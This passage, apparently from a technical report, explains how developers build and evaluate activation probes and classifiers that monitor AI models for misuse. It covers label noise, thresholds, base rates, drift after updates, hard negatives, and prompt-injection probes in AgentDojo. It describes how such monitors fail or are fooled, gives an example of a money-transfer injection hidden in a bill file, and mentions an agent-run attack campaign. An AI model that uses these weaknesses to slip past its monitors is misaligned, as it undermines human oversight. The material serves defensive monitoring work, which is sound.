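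Refusal filters make mistakes too. The simplest kind searches a reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Mishra and colleagues tested one model that often began helpful answers with "As an AI", which the filter counted as refusals, and another that refused by changing the subject, which the filter counted as answers. Karne used language models to sort replies into "complied", "refused" and "deflected", and two people confirmed that the labels were accurate. The "deflected" label keeps evasive replies from entering the training set as examples of harmful help.

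Karne also had the graders judge each answer against the original request, not the softened version the model received. A grader who sees only an innocent-sounding question may miss the harm in a detailed answer. This method works in experiments, where the researcher knows the original aim, but in a real conversation the labeller has to infer the aim from context.

### After a model update

After an update, the probe's weights may no longer fit the new model's activations, and the old replies may no longer be on-policy.

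Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the first effect by training linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applying them unchanged to updated versions of the models. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. With 12 kinds of update, six layers and five training samples per probe, the design had 2,880 combinations, and Duan completed 2,520 of them.

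Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer can run these matrices separately or merge them into the model. QLoRA does the same with a quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and any AUROC below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

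| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The frequency of large drops also varied by task. They occurred in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the last task. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

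**Keeping the probe** takes the least work. Duan's results support keeping it after quantization, with a quick check, but not after fine-tuning. A developer can sometimes repair the old probe by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The probe then scores A·h′, where h′ is the new model's activation vector. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half the lost AUROC. The probes for harmful prompts recovered fully, to about 0.955, against 0.951 before the update.

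Duan studied updates that kept the model's architecture and tokenizer, so the results don't extend to a move between model generations. If the new model's activation vectors have a different length, the old probe's weights can't be applied without a map between the two activation spaces.

Running the old texts through the new model and refitting the probe also corrects the activations. In 42 combinations that Duan checked, retraining on the new model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The activations therefore still contained the information, but in a form that the old probe weights couldn't detect. This method needs no new labels if the developer's definition of harm hasn't changed, but the replies in the training data still come from the old model.

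**Sampling new replies** is the only one of these remedies that updates both the activations and the writing. However, harmful examples become scarce again, and even scarcer if the new model refuses more reliably. The developer also has to grade the new replies, because the old labels apply only to the old ones.

Duan's main experiment can't show how much new replies would add, because it used the same prompts before and after each update. In a small additional test of 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read replies and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts, which suggests that reply probes need particular attention.

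If the developer combines the old model's harmful replies with the new model's harmless ones, which are easy to collect, the probe could separate the classes by which model wrote them. To avoid this, the developer can reuse both classes from the old set and add the new model's replies only where both classes are available. If there are too few new harmful replies for training, the developer can still use them as a test set and use the new model's harmless replies to set the threshold.

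## Real user traffic as training data and as the test

Production traffic matches deployment most closely because it consists of the exchanges the probe will monitor. The prompts come from real users, who make typing errors and leave out context, and the replies come from the guarded model. Traffic contains a huge number of harmless exchanges but very few harmful ones. If 10 exchanges in every million are harmful, a developer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of finding one.

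Harmless examples are therefore easy to collect. A random sample of 100,000 unlabelled exchanges would contain about one harmful exchange, so a developer can label the whole sample harmless with almost no errors. Most harmful examples have to come from elsewhere. If all the harmful examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones come from traffic, the probe can take a shortcut and separate them by whether a language model or a person wrote the prompt. Keeping synthetic harmless examples in the training set, or adding a few real harmful ones, weakens this shortcut.

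### Adding a few real examples

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much a few real examples improve a probe already trained on synthetic ones. Four of their six test collections had a separate development set, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. The team started with a probe trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages and gave it 20 more passes over a small random sample of development examples. For comparison, they trained other probes on the development examples alone.

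Adding 32 examples, 16 of each class, already raised the mean AUROC. With more examples, the probe overtook the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which had beaten the probes trained only on synthetic messages. Probes trained on both synthetic and development examples did better than probes trained only on development examples. This advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew, but remained at 256.

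Mixing real and synthetic messages from the start gave slightly worse results than training on the real ones last, even though the mixture included five copies of each real example. With 32 real examples, those copies make up only 2% of the mixture, and the rest is synthetic.

The examples that McKenzie and colleagues call "deployment samples" come from the same labelled collections as the tests, not from live traffic, so the probe may have learned some quirks of those collections. In traffic with 10 harmful exchanges per million, collecting 16 harmful examples would mean finding every harmful exchange among 1.6 million. Fine-tuning the language-model monitors on the development examples might have improved them too, but the team didn't do this.

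### Training with very few harmful examples

A developer who has only a handful of real harmful examples can pair them with an equal number of harmless ones or with thousands. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared the two options in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, later retitled *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Their tasks were spam and honesty, not misuse. They probed Gemma 2 9B for spam, using up to 1,750 legitimate emails, and Llama-3.3-70B for honesty, using up to 340 honest answers. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs.

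Such lopsided training data needs a weighted loss. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, a probe that called every email legitimate would be right 99.7% of the time. The usual correction, which Tyagi and Heimersheim applied to their linear probes, gives each example the weight

weight = N / (2 · N_c)

Here N is the total number of examples and N_c is the number in the example's class. Each spam email has a weight of 175.5 and each legitimate one about 0.5, so the two classes count equally.

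The table shows how training on all the negative examples instead of a balanced set changed the results, averaged over the five best probes. The SMS rows are for probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
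| | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives probably help because an activation vector has thousands of numbers. With only five examples of each class, many directions separate the classes perfectly, and most of them reflect accidental differences between the ten emails. Another 1,745 legitimate emails rule out many of those directions. But the added negatives are all emails, which may be why the benefit didn't carry over to text messages. A probe trained on harmless examples from only one product could have the same problem on another.

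Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the share caught at a 1% FPR by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Generating 10 or 20 times as many lowered performance, especially when they started with very few real examples. The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were nearly identical.

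Misuse is likely to be harder than spam, which is a simple concept for a language model. The researchers also kept only emails that the model itself could classify correctly. Misuse comes in many kinds, and Checkervarty's probes needed roughly 7 to 17 examples to make half their gain on a single kind. Ten harmful examples spread over phishing, malware and network intrusion would therefore include too few of each.

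### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges and 10 of them are harmful. A probe that catches 80% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1% raises 8 true alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 exchanges, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 126 is right. In general, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

precision = TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

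where TPR is the share of harmful exchanges caught and π is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. For half the alarms to be right, this probe would need an FPR of 0.0008%, or 8 false alarms per million.

On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, the same probe would raise 800 true alarms and one false one, a precision of 99.9%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful examples caught, would be 0.89, compared with 0.016 on the million exchanges. Pramod and colleagues therefore warn that a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to performance in deployment, because benchmarks contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does.

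A high AUROC doesn't rule this problem out. A probe could score 1% of harmless exchanges, say advanced chemistry questions, above every harmful exchange, and the other 99% below all of them. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but at an FPR of 0.1% it would catch nothing, because chemistry questions would set off all its alarms. The probe with 8 true alarms is far more useful, even though its AUROC could be only 0.90 if the harmful exchanges it misses score no higher than ordinary harmless ones.

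Karne's results show a milder version of this problem. On requests whose harmful aim was only implied, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught 43% of them at an FPR of 1%.

The scores themselves are also misleading when a probe has learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Even if a score of 0.88 means an 88% chance of harm on balanced data, the developer has to adjust the logit z for the base rate in traffic:

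z′ = z + ln[π / (1 − π)]

With 10 harmful exchanges per million, the adjustment is −11.5. A score of 0.88, which is a logit of 2, becomes a logit of −9.5, or a chance of about 1 in 13,500. The formula also assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities on balanced data, but they often aren't. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' scores were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. A score of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning in deployment, and the developer has to find a threshold some other way.

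### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold without any harmful examples, developers usually run a sample of harmless traffic through the guarded model, sort the probe's scores, and choose the value that flags only as many exchanges as they can tolerate. With 100,000 exchanges and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. Pramod and colleagues point out that the FPR depends only on harmless traffic, so it stays the same however common misuse is. Because misuse is rare, nearly everything a monitor flags is harmless, so the share of all traffic flagged, which a developer can track without labelling anything, is a good estimate of the FPR.

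This method can fail for monitors that give only a few distinct scores, such as a language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10. If 2% of harmless conversations receive a 10, any threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least 2%. A probe's logits can take many more values, so ties are much less of a problem.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) works out how many harmless examples a developer needs. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless examples. The true FPR is above a chosen limit α only if all n examples happened to score below the level that a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The chance of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, so to keep it below δ, the developer needs

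n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%, n is 59, and for at most 0.1%, it is 2,995. The examples have to be independent, so 59 messages from one user would not be enough. The calculation also doesn't estimate how many harmful exchanges the probe will catch. A larger sample makes the threshold more reliable, but it can't separate harmful scores from harmless ones or make the examples resemble the traffic the probe will monitor.

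Researchers without access to production traffic often use WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts, or 100 prompts. A monitor set to flag 0.1% of the same sample would flag only 10, and by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Refusal rates on WildChat can differ substantially from those on a company's own traffic. To compare two systems of text classifiers at the same refusal rate, Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore 1.4 times the production rate for one system and 2.6 times for the other, so a single correction wouldn't have worked for both. WildChat has a further mismatch for probes that monitor replies, because ChatGPT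 wrote its replies, which makes them off-policy for any other company's model.

### Anthropic's month-long trial

A shadow deployment avoids this mismatch. The developer runs a new monitor on live traffic and records what it would have flagged, without letting it affect users. Cunningham and colleagues did this with traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Their probe, trained on synthetic exchanges, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

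Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system flagged about 500. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe had escalated. If the probe had blocked replies by itself at the same threshold, it would have interrupted one exchange in 18. For each escalated exchange, the system combined the logits of the probe and a text classifier:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

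For example, if the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined logit is −0.6, which gives a score of 0.35. The classifier's negative logit, which indicates a harmless exchange, outweighs the probe's positive one.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are almost the same if misuse is rare. For example, if 10 exchanges per million are harmful, at most 10 of the 500 refusals per million could be correct.

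Anthropic calls the result an 87% drop from its first classifiers, which added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. The result compares less favourably with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, and with a cascade of two text classifiers without a probe, which refused only 0.036%. The main advantages of adding the probe were that the extra computation fell from 27.8% to 3.5% of what the older system needed, and that red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query. The refusal rates come from different periods and sometimes different models, so small differences between them may not mean much.

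Cunningham and colleagues also report the 0.036% figure in the abstract of the paper's ICLR conference version, together with a 5.4-fold reduction in computation. Both numbers describe the cascade without a probe. The first preprint instead highlights a 0.05% refusal rate and a 40-fold reduction for the system with the probe. The shadow deployment figures above are from that preprint.

The trial couldn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed. If it missed 2 harmful exchanges in every million, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges would have about a 2% chance of finding one. Developers therefore have to estimate the false negative rate (FNR) from red-team transcripts or other collections of harmful examples, even when they have plenty of traffic.

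### Privacy, labels and permission

Before using real conversations, a developer may have to remove names, addresses and other personal details. Replacing a name with a placeholder changes the activations for that token and can affect those for every later token, although the probe will run on unedited text in deployment. If real traffic supplies only harmless examples and the synthetic harmful ones contain ordinary names, the probe can also learn to use placeholders as a sign that a conversation is harmless. The developer can avoid this shortcut by replacing real names with invented ones or by editing both classes in the same way.

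Redaction may also distort a threshold. Karne's thresholds, set to flag 1% of WildChat, flagged 2.0–3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. About 28% of those prompts contain redaction markers. The collections differ in other ways too, so redaction may not be the cause.

Labelling is a bigger problem for harmful examples than for harmless ones. Suppose 10 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a language model finds all 10 but also wrongly marks 1% of the rest as harmful. Only 10 of the about 10,010 examples it labels harmful are correct, so a probe trained on them would mostly learn the labeller's mistakes. A person or a second, stricter check has to confirm the harmful labels. The false alarms can still be used as hard negatives.

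Some misuse is visible only across several exchanges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in an operation like this may look harmless, so a labeller who sees one exchange at a time would miss the pattern.

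Developers also can't use all the traffic they monitor. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta, is for organisations that don't want Anthropic to keep their data. The customer stores the prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across requests and send the customer's security team a case file without the prompts or replies. According to Help Net Security, staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

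This arrangement protects customers but removes useful training data. Anthropic is offering the service to organisations that do sensitive security work, which can closely resemble misuse. For example, a company testing its own network may send requests much like an attacker's. If those requests cause false alarms, Anthropic can't collect them as harmless examples for the next probe. It has to invent similar ones or find them in the traffic of customers who allow training on their data.

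Limits on how long data is kept can also make traffic harder to reuse. Users of Claude Fable 5 must allow Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That permission doesn't necessarily cover training on the data. If a developer deletes the text after 30 days, it can't run those exchanges through a later model.

### What developers disclose

Among the large developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how it makes training data for probes. Its published method relies on synthetic exchanges, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data "more representative of production traffic" could improve classifiers. Google's fullest account is the study by Kramár and colleagues, which also draws on traffic from different Google products.

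OpenAI introduced probes, which it calls activation classifiers, on two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. When a probe detects a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. A false alarm delays the reply, which continues if the check finds nothing wrong. According to the system card, OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ. The card's description of the probes doesn't give the source of the training examples, so it isn't clear how much production traffic OpenAI used.

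The same card does describe the data used to train the models to refuse dangerous biology requests. This data includes synthetic examples, production examples and "semi-synthetic" examples that start from threat scenarios. But OpenAI keeps this training separate from that of its classifiers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same requests. The probes may therefore use different data.

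OpenAI's test set for the monitoring system combines borderline or possibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour that it hasn't seen in production. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The full system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, but OpenAI doesn't report a matching false positive rate. If 10 in every million exchanges were harmful, catching 80% of them could mean 8 true alarms among 1,000 false ones or among 10,000, depending on the threshold.

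A test set drawn from production can still be unlike ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult production conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them poorly. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but a probe threshold set on it would probably be too high, because difficult harmless conversations tend to score higher than ordinary ones.

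OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks that don't appear directly related to security. The safeguards include monitors other than probes, and OpenAI plans to keep adjusting them after release to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

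## Hard negatives: how they are made and mined

A hard negative is a harmless example that resembles a harmful one enough to cause false alarms. Training on hard negatives teaches a probe not to flag similar text. It can also change which features the probe relies on, which sometimes helps it catch real misuse that looks nothing like synthetic examples of misuse.

### How one added example removes a shortcut

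Let h be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Let s be 1 if the prompt has the polished style of a language model and 0 if it reads like a real user's message. Suppose a developer's harmful examples are all synthetic, so (h, s) = (1, 1), and the harmless ones all come from user traffic, so (h, s) = (0, 0).

A maximum-margin probe puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example of each class. Its logit is z = w_h·h + w_s·s + b, and finding it means finding the smallest weights that give harmful examples a logit of at least 1 and harmless ones a logit of at most −1:

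w_h + w_s + b ≥ 1 and b ≤ −1

Together these require w_h + w_s ≥ 2. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w_h = w_s = 1, so the probe is

z = h + s − 1

The probe relies on harm and style equally, because nothing in the training data separates them. A real harmful prompt, at (1, 0), gets a logit of 0, which puts it exactly on the boundary.

Now the developer adds one harmless synthetic example, at (0, 1). This adds the condition w_s + b ≤ −1, which together with the first condition forces w_h to be at least 2. The smallest solution is w_h = 2 and w_s = 0:

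z = 2h − 1

The probe's output no longer depends on style. The real harmful prompt gets a logit of 1, as high as the synthetic ones, although the developer added no real harmful examples.

The shortcut does more damage when style affects the activations more than harm does. If synthetic prompts have s = 3 instead of 1, the original probe is z = 0.2h + 0.6s − 1, and it clearly misses a real harmful prompt, which scores −0.8. Adding a harmless example at (0, 3) again changes the probe to z = 2h − 1.

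The algebra is the same if s stands for attack vocabulary. The hard negative is then a security worker's question about malware, and the prompt at (1, 0) is a harmful request in everyday words. Training on the security worker's question makes the probe better at catching the harmful request.

Real probes usually minimise an average loss over thousands of training examples, so a single hard negative changes little. The example also assumes that the activations contain a clean signal for harm. If that signal is weak, a probe that can no longer use its shortcut may catch fewer attacks.

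### Ways to make hard negatives

**Experts can write harmless requests that resemble attacks.** For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues used requests selected by cybersecurity experts, such as one to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They gave false alarms on these requests a weight of 2, false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic a weight of 50, and missed attacks a weight of 5. Experts know which legitimate questions sound dangerous, but their time is limited.

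**Matched negatives** start from a harmful example and change only what makes it harmful. A language model can write both versions together. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) combined rules from Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution with invented users and persuasion tactics, such as an appeal to authority. For each combination, a model wrote a request for prohibited information and a legitimate scientific question on a related topic. The same users and tactics appear in both classes, so neither predicts the label. The topics are related but not identical, so a probe could still learn some differences in subject.

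**One way to make hard negatives is to put dangerous terms in harmless contexts.** He et al. paired about 64 terms linked to biological weapons with 12 everyday contexts, including crossword clues, typing corrections and translations. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each pairing, and a second model rated how suspicious it looked. The team used the 448 prompts with the lowest rating as a test set. Every probe, as well as a fine-tuned text classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. But they are fairly easy for hard negatives, because the filter removed any prompt that the second model rated even slightly suspicious.

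**A conversation can approach a harmful topic without turning harmful.** Such conversations share their early turns with gradual attacks, so a probe trained on both can't use the opening as evidence of harm. Kramár and colleagues built a synthetic set of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues' "refusal twins" serve the same purpose for AI agents.

It also helps to record why each negative looks suspicious. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a generator of artificial company activity logs for testing intrusion detectors. The generator adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an incident, and labels each kind separately so that researchers can trace every false alarm to a cause. A probe developer could label negatives as malware analysis, password recovery or network scanning, and check after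 each round of training which kinds still set off the probe.

Hard negatives may not be enough if the probe gives too much weight to a few tokens. He et al. point out that Anthropic's probe from Cunningham et al. still raised false alarms on scientific text after training on plenty of harmless science. They attribute this to its loss, which concentrates on the highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows and, for harmless exchanges only, penalises uneven scores. With the same training data, log-space AUROC on two biology tests rose from 65% to 82% for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

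On the 448 keyword prompts, however, ordinary AUROC rose by only 1.5 percentage points for that model and 2.7 for a Qwen model, possibly because the windows overlap. Each token falls in 16 windows, so one extreme score can still raise all eight windows in the average.

### The mining loop

Developers can't think of every harmless request that will set off a probe, but they can find many of them in production traffic. The procedure is a loop:

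1. Set aside some traffic for testing, preferably from other users and a later period. Score the rest with the current probe.
2. Sort the exchanges by score and take the highest, for example the top 1,000 of a million.
3. Have a person or a slower, more accurate model label each one.
4. Add the confirmed harmless exchanges to the training set as negatives and the confirmed harmful ones as positives. Leave out any that remain in doubt.
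5. Refit the probe on the old and new examples together, and choose a new threshold.
6. Measure the false positive rate on the traffic set aside in step 1, and the false negative rate on a separate collection of harmful examples.

The developer repeats the loop until false alarms on fresh traffic stop falling. Step 6 needs untouched data because a probe nearly always improves on the false alarms it has just trained on. It also needs harmful examples, because a probe can reduce false alarms by giving everything a lower score.

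The main danger is skipping step 3. A developer can label a random sample of traffic harmless without checking it, but can't safely do this with the exchanges the probe ranks highest. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a random 1,000 would contain 0.1 harmful exchanges on average, but the probe's top 1,000 may contain 80. Labelling those 1,000 harmless would mislabel 8% of them.

Those 80 are also the harmful exchanges that the probe detected best. If the training set has another 120 correctly labeled examples of the same kind, 40% of the 200 are now mislabeled. Cross-entropy loss on these examples is then lowest at a score of 0.6, when the score should be close to 1. A better probe makes the problem worse because it gives more of the harmful exchanges top scores.

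Search engineers have the same problem when they train ranking models. Their hard negatives are passages that score highly for a query but that nobody has marked as relevant, and some of them are relevant. They call these passages "false negatives", meaning mislabelled training examples rather than attacks that a monitor missed. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) explains that random sampling rarely selects false negatives, while a stronger search system ranks more of them near the top. According to *ARHN* (2026), false negatives make training less stable because they give the model conflicting signals.

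The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how developers can deal with false negatives by filtering the candidates with simple rules, rescoring them with a slower and more accurate model, or having a large language model check them. On one standard set of search questions, removing suspected false negatives raised performance from 81.9 to 84.1. Checking with a large language model is the most powerful method, according to the survey, but it takes a lot of computation.

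*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used language models to relabel doubtful negatives but did not check the positives, because human assessors had labelled them. Positives in misuse data often lack human labels, since a language model may have written and labelled them as well as the negatives.

Even a good labeller makes some errors. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 80 harmful exchanges and wrongly marks 5% of the 920 harmless ones as harmful. Then 8 of the 882 exchanges it labels harmless are actually harmful (0.9%), but 46 of the 118 it labels harmful are actually harmless (39%). The new negatives are therefore accurate enough to use, while the new positives need a second check.

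With that check, mining becomes an efficient way to find real misuse. In this example, a reviewer finds about 72 harmful exchanges by reading the top 1,000, while the same reviewer would need to read about 800,000 random exchanges to find as many. The loop misses the 20 harmful exchanges that scored too low to reach the top 1,000, so the developer still needs red-team transcripts or synthetic examples to cover those.

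A developer can also mine whole topics. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found harmless categories that an earlier classifier refused too often, added them to the constitution, and retrained, which reduced false positives. This method avoids the worst label noise because the developer chooses the label before a model writes the examples. It also needs no user text in the training set, although synthetic examples may miss the details that caused the original false alarms.

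New attacks need harmless counterparts as well. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) fine-tuned a detector on web pages with malicious pop-ups, which cut the attacks' success rate against two web agents from about 90% to zero. But the detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups whether or not they were malicious. When the researchers replaced the malicious text with legitimate notices, its false alarm rate was 38.9% on one agent and 76.7% on the other, up from 1.1% before fine-tuning.

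### An experiment with matched negatives

The most detailed test of matched negatives for probes concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran six open models as agents in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking.

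Earlier researchers trained such probes on attacked runs only. The positives were moments just after the agent read an injection, and the negatives were other moments in the same runs. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output, without using the model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on the usual test. A probe could therefore score very well on that test by tracking the position in the conversation and the amount of text.

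To expose these shortcuts, they made several versions of each moment. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker has put a request to transfer money inside the bill file:

- The **clean twin** is the same moment with an ordinary bill.
- The **look-alike** keeps the attack's formatting, including a block that claims to be an important message from the user, but contains a harmless notice about a meeting.
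- The **harmless instruction** is a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The **plain-text attack** keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting around it.

They then trained the same kind of classifier twice, once on the usual data and once on that data plus clean runs (including the twins), look-alikes, and plain-text attacks as extra positives. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at a threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications appeared in training with different tasks, while "new" ones did not appear in training.

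| Test case | Should be flagged? | Familiar applications, before → after | New applications, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 59% → 17% | 39% → 6% |
| Look-alike | No | 95% → 11% | 81% → 10% |
| Harmless instruction | No | 81% → 33% | 58% → 15% |
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 97% → 96% | 89% → 58% |

In familiar applications, the additions removed most false alarms with almost no loss of detection. In new applications, false alarms also fell sharply, but the probe missed far more plain-text attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath tried the additions one at a time, look-alikes alone lowered detection of these attacks from 87% to 60%, and twins alone lowered it to 76%. The probe could no longer rely on formatting and had to recognise the request itself, which it did less well in an application it had never seen.

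Part of the drop comes from the threshold, because the new probe gave lower scores overall in new applications. It ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins slightly better than before, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.82.

Results for attacks that had fooled the agent also depended on the threshold. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the share of these attacks caught in new applications rose from 69% to 82%. When it was set the same way on the new application's own traffic, the share fell from 82% to 74%. A developer can't tell from the false alarm figures alone whether the additions will help.

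Close matching mattered more than the number of harmless examples. In familiar applications, adding clean twins lowered false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation lowered them only to 45%. The twins came from 111 to 139 distinct moments per model, compared with more than 12,000 ordinary negatives.

The benefit carried over only partly to other formats. When the researchers put harmless notices into two attack templates for which the probe had seen no look-alikes, it still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. A simple text classifier improved in much the same way, so the gain came from the data, not from anything special about activations.

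Prompt injection is a related target, but it is distinct from misuse. Researchers insert the injections themselves, so they know the labels and can easily remove the text. A misuse probe has to detect what the user wants, and removing only the harmful purpose from a request usually means rewriting it.

### Can a probe judge purpose?

*The Entanglement Wall* tested probes on 450 rewritten pairs of requests. In each pair, one asks for something that would enable harm, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis or content moderation. Language models drafted the pairs, and the author, Dominik Schwarz, reviewed and labelled them all by hand. The main results come from a set of 70 pairs.

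Schwarz fitted probes for five models to 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, then set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on broad test data but fell to 0.701–0.860 on the 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the same thresholds, the probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. They blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous, so a good result on one set of hard negatives doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

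The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83–93% of pairs, but this isn't enough for a usable threshold. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. The order is right in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scored 4.

With new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the average error across the two classes was still 23–33%. At their own thresholds, more flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

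Training directly on the pairs gave much better results. For the three models that Schwarz tested this way, the AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.980–0.995 and the average error was 4–11%. The same classifiers reached 0.930–0.982 on two other sets, of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore contained information that separated the two kinds of request, but the probes trained on the broad data had not learned to use it.

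That information may come partly from wording. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on the same labels, so the vocabulary of the two classes must still differ. A language model that checked the matched pairs agreed with 94% of the labels but judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72% of pairs. Writing matched negatives to a recipe can introduce a new shortcut while removing an old one.

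The paper's subtitle calls probes "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". The results support this for probes trained on broad data. The claim is too strong for probes in general, because training on matched pairs recovered most of the distinction for requests that state their purpose.

The experiment doesn't test requests with no stated purpose. Schwarz's rules marked a request as uncertain if a reader couldn't determine the action, target, authorisation or likely effect, and only pairs with a clear contrast entered the study. Suppose an attacker and a security worker both type "How does this persistence mechanism work?", asking how a piece of malware survives a restart. If the earlier conversation and the system prompt are also the same, the activations are identical, so a probe gives both requests the same score whatever hard negatives it was trained on.

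A probe can at best estimate how often such a request is meant to cause harm. If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, flagging the question produces 999 false alarms for each correct flag. The same limit applies to a text classifier or a human reviewer who sees only the same words. To do better, the developer needs evidence from outside the message, such as a verified employer or the account's other requests.

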